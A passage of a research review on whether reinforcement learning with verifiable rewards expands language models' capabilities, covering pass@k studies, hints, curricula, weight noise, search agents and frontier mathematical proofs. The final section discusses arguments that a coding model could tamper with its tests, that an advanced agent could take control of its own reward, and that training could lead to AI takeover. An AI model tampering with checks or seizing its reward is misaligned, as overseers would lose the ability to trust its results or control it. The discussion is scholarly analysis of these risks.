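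The model already had the parts it needed, either knowledge of the string functions or the ability to do single arithmetic operations in the relevant setting. When Zhang and colleagues removed nearly all examples of a setting from pretraining, RL could not make up for their absence. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught the model only one of two strategies, RL did not produce the other. The Manufactoria language was new to the model, but the prompt explained its components, and the method resembles a familiar kind of program.

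The model had not already mastered the combination of those parts. But it already solved nearly all word problems with up to 10 operations within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had no room to rise and any further gain was sharpening by definition. Zhao and colleagues' models had likewise seen many solutions to similar problems in training, and RL mostly selected among them.

The model also had to be able to earn rewards on some training problems that required the new combination. Problems with a single function earned rewards but didn't require combining functions. The hardest word problems and Manufactoria puzzles required new combinations, but the model hardly ever earned a reward on them. For word problems, the solution was to train on problems at the edge of the model's competence. For Manufactoria, it was to give partial credit or to train on a closely related family of easier puzzles.

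In all these cases, RL discovered new combinations of familiar steps or longer chains of them. When a task required a different kind of idea, as with the bouncing balls that repeat their paths, RL added almost nothing. These experiments don't prove that RL can't go further, since most of the runs were short and used models with at most 4 billion parameters.

It is unclear whether these findings apply to large models trained on ordinary problems. An experimenter can list the parts of a string problem, but nobody has a complete list of the parts of a mathematical proof, and a large pretraining corpus probably contains many partial combinations of them. Larger models have learned more parts, which could allow them to form more combinations. But size can also change the outcome in ways that experiments on small models would not reveal. In *Echo Chamber*, for example, the larger model converged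 on a different format.

The toy experiments also concentrate training on a narrow set of problems. Sun and colleagues estimate that a model may need hundreds or thousands of steps to learn to solve a hard problem. In a large mixed dataset, each hard problem comes up only occasionally, so a run could end before the model has made much progress on it.

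## Longer, harder and larger training runs

If hard problems need hundreds or thousands of training steps, an ordinary RLVR run could end before the model discovers much. Researchers have tried to get models to discover more in mathematics, code and puzzles by training for longer, helping the model with problems it always fails, adding noise to its weights, and starting from a much larger model. Some of these methods also give the model outside hints or solutions, so a rise in coverage might come from that help rather than from reinforcement learning.

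### Training for longer

ProRL is a prominent example of a long run. Its developers, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), claim in their paper's title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL as evidence that long, carefully controlled training can do this.

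The claim fits the generated puzzles that ProRL trained on, where Wu and colleagues found its clearest gains. On their other benchmarks, they found that coverage fell from about 75% to 72%, even with thousands of attempts per problem. Long training therefore didn't raise coverage in general. The gains came on a kind of task used in training, which agrees with the earlier finding that discovery depends on the training problems.

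ProRL's starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and this kind of distillation can raise coverage by itself. Measuring ProRL's gains against the starting model excludes that contribution. But the skills that the long run combined came partly from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner, so ProRL is weak evidence about what long training would do for a model that has only been pretrained.

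### Hints after every attempt fails

If every rollout on a problem fails, an ordinary GRPO update gets no training signal from that problem. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) measured how often models learn to solve such problems anyway, then tried to help them with hints.

They first trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for 256 steps each. The study covered more than 500,000 problems in mathematics, science and code. On ten benchmarks, they looked at problems that a model got wrong on a single try before training but right on a single try afterward. If the untrained model had solved a problem at least once in 16 samples, they called the improvement self-distillation, because the model had become reliable at something it could already do. If all 16 samples had failed, they called it capability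 gain.

Self-distillation accounted for most of the improvement at every model size, but every model also showed some capability gain. Each model learned to solve about a quarter of the problems it had initially got wrong, or roughly 800 of 3,195 for the smallest model and 380 of 1,532 for the largest.

Failing in sixteen samples is weak evidence that the untrained model can't solve a problem. Even a problem it solves 5% of the time has a 44% chance of going unsolved in all sixteen, so with more samples some of the capability gain would turn out to be self-distillation.

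For the hints, GPT-4o read each problem with its reference solution and wrote three to five suggestions, which became more specific but left out the calculations. Whenever all of the model's rollouts on a problem failed, the model tried again with the hints in its prompt. The update then trained it to produce the successful responses without the hints, giving each one a weight based on the ratio

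$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(y \mid q, h)}$$

where $q$ is the problem, $h$ the hints and $y$ the response. The algorithm applies this ratio to each token separately.

The weight is small if the model would hardly ever write the response without help. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the extra progress from hints of a given quality is proportional to $p(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the success rate on the problem without hints and $k$ is the number of rollouts. With 16 rollouts, this is largest when $p$ is about 6%, and about 22,000 times smaller when $p$ is one in a million. By this analysis, hints mainly speed up learning on problems that the model already solves occasionally. The actual algorithm may also help with problems the model solves more rarely, because Nath and colleagues removed clipping and gave extra weight to unlikely tokens.

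They tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 93,700 mathematics problems. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 40.4% | 53.8% |
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| GRPO with hints after failure | 51.0% | 70.2% |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for 9 points of the 12-point rise in pass@16, and the hints account for the other 3. The hints helped most on AIME 2025, where the model trained with them solved 14 of the 30 problems within 16 attempts, compared with 9 after ordinary GRPO and 4 before training. Ordinary GRPO did slightly better on AIME 2024, solving 18 problems compared with 17 with hints. Hints also helped a 32-billion-parameter model, whose average pass@16 was 74.1% with them and 71.8% with ordinary GRPO.

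Outside information clearly entered this training, since GPT-4o had seen the solutions. Yet fine-tuning directly on those solutions lowered pass@16 below that of the untrained model. The solutions helped only when the model had to work out its own response from a hint. Too many hints were harmful. When the model received them on every problem, average pass@1 was only 41.0%. (The paper also offers a proof that selective hints are better, but the inequality it derives points the other way, so the support comes from the experiment.)

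The hinted runs also generated more rollouts, because every failed group led to a second one. A control run with the same number of extra rollouts but no hints would show how much of the 3-point gain came from the hints' content. The tests stopped at 16 samples, so they can't show whether the advantage would last at the larger sample counts where base models usually catch up.

### A curriculum with a few written solutions

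Cai and colleagues gave the model complete solutions, but only to a small number of problems. They trained five models on a subset of DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems, in three rounds. Each round had three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, with three different random seeds. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
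2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems. The model solves some of these only rarely and failed the others in all 256 attempts. The researchers fine-tune the model on the solutions.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of difficulty that includes hard problems but, in most rounds, also some it can already solve.

The researchers compared the results with the starting models and with ordinary RLVR. These values of pass@256 are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, calculated from the paper's figures:

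| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, 538 test problems were unsolved before training, and the curriculum made 226 of them solvable within 256 attempts. Since 350 problems were unsolved afterward, the models must have lost about 38 that they had solved before training, far fewer than we would expect if the gains were due to chance.

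However, the counts don't fully match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper reports 86. The single-attempt (pass@1) scores are also uncertain, because the main table gives the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B 63.9% on MATH500, whereas the appendix gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as pass@2.

Some of the starting scores are surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of AIME 2024 and 12% of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts per problem. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Base, which is half the size and has no fine-tuning, solved 62% of four years of AIME problems with the same number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge other models' reasoning, scored 15% on MATH500 in a single attempt.

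One possible cause is that these models ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. Cai and colleagues don't state the token limit for responses. If responses were often cut off, training that made them shorter would raise coverage without adding new solutions. The teacher's solutions could also have taught the models to put the final answer in the format the grader expected. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did, which suggests much of that model's gain didn't depend on the curriculum.

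Qwen2.5-7B provides better evidence because it had only been pretrained and its starting scores are more plausible. Its pass@256 rose from 40% to 52% on AIME 2024 and from 27% to 46% on AIME 2025. These gains count as discovery at 256 samples but may not at larger budgets, since Yue and colleagues found that the same base model could solve 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (77%) in 1,024 attempts.

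The study doesn't separate the effects of the teacher's solutions, the choice of problems and the repeated rounds. There were only 60 to 103 solutions per model over all three rounds, but small amounts of such text can have large effects, as they did in the earlier experiment with SmolLM3-3B.

The training problems show that repeated rounds did little for two of the three models with published counts. The table lists how many of the 1,948 training problems each model failed in all its attempts:

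| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

In the first round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received 25 written solutions and then trained only on problems it had never solved. The number of unsolved problems, originally 113, fell by 72. The teacher had solved only 15 of the 113, so most of the improvement was on problems whose solutions the model had not seen.

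That doesn't prove the teacher's solutions were necessary. By the paper's calculation, a problem that goes unsolved in 256 attempts can still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. At a success rate of 0.5%, a group of 8 rollouts contains a success 4% of the time, so ordinary GRPO would eventually get some reward if it kept returning to these problems. A run on the same problems without the teacher's solutions would show whether choosing the right problems is enough.

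### Noise in the weights

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, tried to improve the model's search without hints or solutions. Before each batch of rollouts, they add a small random number to each of the chosen weights:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The altered model generates the responses and the verifier scores them, but the update changes the original weights θ. To correct for the difference between the two models, the algorithm multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one, with the ratio capped at a fixed maximum.

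Raising the temperature also makes responses more varied, but it adds randomness to each token independently. Noise in the weights stays the same throughout a response, so it can favor one approach from start to finish. This can help with solutions that need several unlikely steps. In the earlier five-move proof, suppose that half of the altered models make each move 18% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. The average is still 10% per move, but the chance of a complete proof rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 10,600, because $0.18^5$ is much larger than $0.1^5$.

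The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and drew 300 responses per problem on five mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@256 was 74.7% for ordinary GRPO, 77.1% with a fixed amount of noise, and 79.5% when the amount varied during training. In the last version, the model writes two trial responses to each problem, and the algorithm increases the noise if the model is unusually confident and the responses are unusually similar. This version also improved accuracy at small $k$, raising pass@2 from 42.7% to 44.1%.

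In a second test, on the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain was much smaller. Fixed noise raised average pass@256 from 72.0% to 72.5% and lowered pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9%. Pass@256 rose by about 3 points on each AIME, so it must have fallen on at least one of the other three benchmarks.

Bai and colleagues argue that weight noise helps most when responses are long. On AIME 2024, where responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, noise gave a pass@256 of 81.6%, compared with 72.7% for the best training temperature. On AIME 2025, where responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, the lead was only 0.6 points. The pattern depends heavily on AIME 2024, where the 8.9-point lead amounts to fewer than three problems.

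These comparisons are with GRPO, so they show that noise preserves or adds coverage relative to ordinary training, but not by how much the trained model exceeds its base. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the base model solved 70.0% of AIME 2024 and 74.4% of OlympiadBench problems at 256 samples. The noise-trained model scored 81.6% and 80.1%, which would be a real expansion if the two groups had used the same test setup.

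The researchers made one direct comparison with the base model, using Gemini to compare the two models' responses to the AIME 2024 problems that the base model failed in all 300 attempts and the noise-trained model solved at least once. The noise-trained model's successful responses typically took an approach that was missing from the base model's 300. This is evidence of discovery at 300 attempts, although a second set of base-model samples might contain some of the same approaches.

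### A trillion parameters

A larger base model may have learned more skills that RL can combine, and it may solve hard problems often enough to earn rewards. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ring-Zero* with Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a pretrained model that has a trillion parameters and uses 63 billion of them for each token. They gave it no written solutions.

The first stage of training used 16 rollouts per problem. The researchers doubled the maximum response length every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000, and switched to harder problems after 2,800 steps. After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024. A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained the same way, reached only 71.7% after 5,200 steps.

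Tang and colleagues propose that discovery comes first and sharpening follows. They tracked pass@1024 early in training and found that it rose and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the period when pass@1024 is rising the discovery phase. They argue that training unlocks reasoning patterns in this phase that lay dormant after pretraining, and that the model learns to use them reliably in the sharpening phase that follows.

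The result differs from that of Yue and colleagues, who found that coverage fell in most of their runs. *Ring-Zero* describes the coverage curve without giving its values or naming the benchmark, and doesn't say whether the researchers sampled the base model 1,024 times. Without the base model's score, a rise between two checkpoints could be growth beyond the base model or recovery from an early loss.

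Even a rise above the base model could have simpler causes than new strategies. Before training, the model may have failed problems because it didn't put its answer in the required tags or didn't finish within the length limit. Tang and colleagues also observed that the model learns to guess as it approaches the limit, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and an unfinished response never does. Over 1,024 attempts, extra guesses can raise coverage on problems with short numerical answers. Ruling out guessing would require checking the reasoning in the solutions to newly solved problems.

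The plateau is also ambiguous. If the test was AIME 2024, where pass@1 reached 89%, coverage may have stopped rising because few problems were left to solve. The training problems may also have become too easy, since RL raised coverage in the controlled experiments only on problems near the edge of the model's competence. In that case, harder training problems could lead the model to discover new strategies again.

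Tang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that knowledge from pretraining sets a rigid upper bound on what RL can achieve. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they didn't vary what the model learned in pretraining. The claim agrees with the controlled studies in which RL couldn't make up for a missing skill, but those studies also found that RL could combine a model's existing skills in new ways.

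At a smaller scale, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also concludes that RL from pretrained models is "not merely reranking" their existing responses. But Yue and colleagues took most of their RL-trained mathematics models from that project, and found that the base models overtook them at large $k$.

*Ring-Zero* also shows that a KL penalty can keep training from collapsing even when it is too weak to change the optimal policy much. The main run used β = 0.0001, which has almost no effect on the optimal policy. When the researchers removed the penalty in tests on the smaller model, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. The software that generated responses and the software that computed updates gave slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and without the penalty this difference grew out of control.

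### Coverage gains by sampling budget

The studies tested coverage at very different budgets and against different models:

| Change to training | Outside help | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer run (ProRL) | Starting model learned from DeepSeek-R1 | Up to 8,192 | Gains on trained puzzles, net losses elsewhere |
| Hints after failure | Hints based on solutions | 16 | 3 points above GRPO, 12 above the base model |
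| Curriculum | 60–103 written solutions per model | 256 | 10 points above the starting models |
| Noise in the weights | None | 256 | 0.5 to 5 points above GRPO |
| Trillion-parameter model | None | 1,024 | Rise, then plateau, with no stated base score |

Hints, the curriculum and weight noise all raised coverage at the budgets tested, but only weight noise did so without outside help. Its advantage over GRPO is well supported for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Sampling the base model and the noise-trained model several thousand times each on the same problems could settle whether that advantage amounts to discovery at a larger budget.

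## Tool-using agents and frontier systems

Most of the models in the earlier experiments wrote one response and stopped. An agent works in rounds. In each round it takes an action, such as running a search, and uses the result to choose the next action. Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many rounds might overcome the limits they found in single responses.

Suppose a task asks for a six-digit code stored in one of 1,000 files, and an index names the right file. An agent that can read the index and then the file gets the code on its first attempt. If it can open only one file, it has to guess which, and succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If it can't open any, it has to guess the code, and succeeds about once in a million attempts. Extra attempts can make up for a missing round of tool use only through guessing, which quickly becomes impractical.

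Any agent with tools can gain this advantage, with or without reinforcement learning. Training could increase it because small improvements at each step multiply, as in the earlier six-step example. To test this, researchers have to give the base and trained agents the same number of rounds.

### Attempts and rounds

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced PASS@(k,T) for this comparison. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt can use up to $T$ rounds of interaction. With $T = 0$, it is ordinary pass@k. They estimated it with the same subset formula, using 64 attempts per problem at each value of $T$.

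The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already fine-tuned. Its only tool was a search that returned the best match from ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Half were comparison questions, where the agent can look up the two facts independently. The other half were bridge questions, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director, where the first search should supply the name needed for the second. They trained a third model by supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations for the same 200 questions.

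These are the numbers of test questions, out of 100 of each kind, that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts with up to five searches. The mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, allowed no searches:

| Questions | Base | RL | Supervised | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 | 1 |

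On bridge questions, the base model scored slightly higher than the RL model on a single attempt, 36.3% against 33.5%, but the RL model overtook it at around four attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks that require dependent searches. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the base model overtaking the RL model as the number of attempts grew.

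Six bridge questions are too few to support this. If training had made no difference, each question that only one model solved would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. Combining the bridge and comparison questions gives 10 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That is some evidence that the RL model was better at search questions in general, but not that it improved on dependent searches in particular.

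The paper also includes a resampling test, which redraws 64 attempts per question at that question's observed success rate. In this test, the RL model gained 2 to 8 bridge questions and lost 1 to 5, and its average lead shrank from four questions to about two. Many of its successes must therefore have been rare ones that another batch of attempts could easily miss. A checkpoint from 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the base model.

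A gain at 64 attempts with no gain at one is also strange for this kind of training, because the reward was for success on a single attempt and nothing in the objective favors giving up reliability for coverage. Zhai and colleagues describe the result as such a trade-off, but noise could produce the same pattern.

### Whether dependent searches explain the gain

If the RL model had learned to chain searches, its lead should be largest when it can make at least two. The numbers of bridge questions solved in 64 attempts don't show this:

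| Searches allowed | Base | RL | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

The RL model solved four more questions than the base model, both with one search and with five. The base model also solved 67 bridge questions with a single search, although Zhai and colleagues argue that one search can't answer them. With only ten paragraphs to search and 64 attempts, an agent can often find the second paragraph directly or guess the answer from the first. A larger collection of documents would make such shortcuts rarer and test the claim better.

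The number of searches allowed also changes how the agent behaves. Zhai and colleagues prove that PASS@(k,T) can't fall as $T$ rises, but the proof assumes that an agent acts the same way under every limit. On comparison questions, the base model's single-attempt accuracy fell from 31.6% with up to two searches to 18.6% with up to five, perhaps because it kept searching when it should have answered. The RL model scored 27.8% with up to five searches, about 9 points above the base model at the same limit but below the base model's score with up to two. Limiting the base model to two searches therefore recovered the improvement without training, as with the opening tokens in the earlier experiments.

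The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. The RL model solved nine bridge questions that the supervised model missed, and the supervised model solved one that the RL model missed. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, since both models trained on the same questions. But the demonstrations followed a fixed template built from HotPotQA's annotations, and the supervised run took 12 minutes, compared with 55 hours for RL. The result shows that RL worked better than training on this set of demonstrations. It doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that imitating a stronger model's reasoning can raise coverage.

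The supervised model also searched in fewer ways. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, it averaged 15 distinct search sequences, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL model. So this RL run did not reduce the variety of searches, unlike the mathematics runs in which diversity collapsed.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting. They argue that RL moves probability toward strategies the base model already has and adds few new ones, so it can expand what the agent solves only if the base model already uses those strategies occasionally. This is hard to reconcile with their formal definition of expansion, which requires a problem the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. The experiment stopped at 64 attempts, so the five gained questions are at most discoveries within that limit.

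The responses to those five questions provide the most suggestive evidence. In each case, the base model's first search found the right paragraph, but the model then repeated the question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The RL model made nearly the same first search and copied the correct name into its second search. This resembles the controlled experiments in which RL taught models to combine steps they already knew, though five examples are too few to show how often this happens.

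*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, instead describes the base model's capability boundaries as "largely unbreached" by RLVR. It attributes this to sparse rewards, the vast number of possible actions, and training that uses only the model's own attempts. These are reasons to expect difficulty rather than measurements of agents at large $k$. A more decisive test would repeat the comparison with thousands of questions, several training runs, and tasks that an agent can't solve by guessing.

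### Proofs that a program can check

Frontier systems, the most capable models at any given time, now solve problems that no person had solved. In mathematics, some of these solutions are proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This rules out lucky guesses, because a proof with an invalid step fails the check.

AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2024, learned from this kind of check. A language model translated mathematics problems into formal statements, and AlphaProof searched for Lean proofs or disproofs of them. It trained on each proof that passed the check, which helped it with harder problems. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. During the contest it also generated variations of the problems and trained on its proofs of them. Such a curriculum, built around a single hard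 problem, could help the system find a proof that it would hardly ever have found before. But AlphaProof also had up to three days to search, so its success does not show how much the extra training contributed.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom chose conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose resolution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

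In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of size $n$ is always at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of $2^n$.

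These counts are a small-sample version of pass@k for the trained model. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. So Astra had not collapsed onto a single solution to either problem. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, but each had only two to five attempts, so its success rate on many of them could still be 10% or more.

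### OpenAI's manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a much larger set of results, from an internal model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The set contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

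About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error in one invalidated an argument and undermined the other two. It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

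By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to the benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August. The written proof may also differ from the formal one. OpenAI's September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, included both. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.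 Even if both proofs are right, anyone studying the model's strategies may not be able to learn how the verified argument works from the written proof.

On October 26, OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on November 10 after checking that its Lean statement matched the problem. The committee had not yet shared the 1,147-page written proof and did not claim to fully understand it. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem accepts only if the solver also proves further properties. The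 Lean check can't settle this dispute because it is about what the theorem means.

### New to the world and new to the model

A proof of an open conjecture is new to the world, but the base model might have been able to produce it if anyone had asked. Training might also teach a model to write a textbook proof that its base model never produces, which would be new relative to the base model but not to the world.

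Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. But pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL could each have taught the model to combine techniques this way, and we can't tell from the finished proof which one did.

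A comparison with older models doesn't isolate the contribution of RL either. Astra may differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in its size, pretraining data, fine-tuning and RL, so its two extra solutions can't be credited to any one of them. The models' results may also differ because people gave them different problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes a report that two earlier models could also prove one of Astra's August results when asked. The earlier models had an advantage, since the person asking already knew that a proof existed. Still, the date of a first proof may be a poor guide to when models became able to find it.

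For frontier systems, we lack evidence of what the base model could already do, because developers mostly don't publish the base model, its pass@k or the mixture of training data. They also select which results to announce. OpenAI says its model failed on thousands of other problems, and Sutherland has asked it to publish them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results.

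### What disclosure would settle it

The most useful disclosure would be a test of the checkpoint the RL run started from. OpenAI could let an outside group run it without releasing the weights, on a fixed list of problems and with the same tools, time limits and number of attempts as the trained model. A base model can fail just because it lacks a good prompt, so the testers should also try several prompt openings and a few worked examples of tool use.

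If the developer had already fine-tuned that checkpoint on solutions from an earlier RL-trained model, the test would measure only what the latest run added. That run could then appear only to sharpen existing strategies, even if earlier RL had discovered them. The developer would also need to disclose where the fine-tuning data came from and, ideally, test the model before it was trained on any of that data. Testing checkpoints along the RL run would show whether a problem became solvable gradually, suddenly or only after training on a related one. *Ring-Zero* reported coverage at checkpoints during training, but not the base model's score.

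Cost limits how much such a test can establish. Astra's successful attempts at problem 74 cost about $159 on average. If the base model's attempts cost the same, showing with 95% confidence that its success rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures, and about $480,000. Even then, the rate could still be one in 10,000. For most open problems, a claim of discovery will therefore have to be limited to what the base model fails to do in hundreds or a few thousand attempts.

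A method that needs fewer samples would be to divide one of the trained model's successful attempts into stages and measure how often the base model completes each stage when given everything before it. If it completes each of five stages 5% of the time, it would follow that route from start to finish about once in 3.2 million attempts, but a few hundred samples per stage would be enough for a rough estimate. The base model's true success rate could be higher, since it might have other ways to solve the problem. The test would still show which stages the base model already handles and which became reliable only after training.

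## What the evidence means for arguments from the limit of optimization

The comparisons so far required a trained model, and most of them required its base model too. For a system that nobody has built, neither is available, so some researchers try to predict its behavior from its training objective. A limit argument does this in three steps:

1. Training rewards R.
2. The policy that maximizes R does X.
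3. A sufficiently trained system will therefore do X.

Arguments from the limit of optimization can be alarming or reassuring. One person might argue that a coding model will tamper with its tests, because tampering earns the reward even when the problem is too hard. Another might argue that a model trained with a perfect verifier will never give a wrong answer, because the optimal policy never does. Both arguments assume that training gets close to the optimum, that the optimum is specific enough to predict the behavior in question, and that sampling can find a way to that behavior.

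### Two arguments about advanced systems

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must learn its goal from the rewards it receives. If its designers send a large reward when something in the world pleases them, the agent "may conclude that what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself". They add that no observation can refute this conclusion, and that the conclusion gives the agent a reason to take control of its own reward.

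Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever a checker accepts its proof. The agent could hypothesize that valid proofs bring reward, or that the checker's "accept" signal does. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as the checker works. They differ only if someone tampers with the checker, and then the signal hypothesis predicts the reward correctly.

Cohen and colleagues say their conclusion depends on "a few assumptions" and discuss ways to avoid the problem, including imitation learning and inferring the goal from human behavior. Cohen and Hutter put the implication more bluntly in an article for The Decoder, writing that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival ..."

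In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) applies related reasoning to a single large neural network trained on a wide variety of tasks, such as software development and novel-writing, with human feedback as the reward. She worries that because people sometimes rate bad work highly, a model that understands its training could get more reward by exploiting their mistakes than by doing what they want. Her claim that this likely leads to AI takeover covers only training without specific countermeasures.

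Neither argument is specifically about RLVR. A program that checks answers doesn't make a human rater's mistakes, but it may accept wrong solutions, and an agent with enough access could alter it.

### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doesn't expect deep reinforcement learning to produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In his example the task is eating pizza, and a reward optimizer would skip the pizza if it could get the reward anyway. He writes that "Reward has the mechanistic effect of chiseling cognition into the agent's network", so an agent rewarded for eating pizza may come to pursue pizza.

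GRPO fits this description because the reward determines the size and direction of an update, but the model never receives it as input. When a correct solution earns a reward, the update strengthens whatever computation produced that solution, whether or not the model has any concept of reward.

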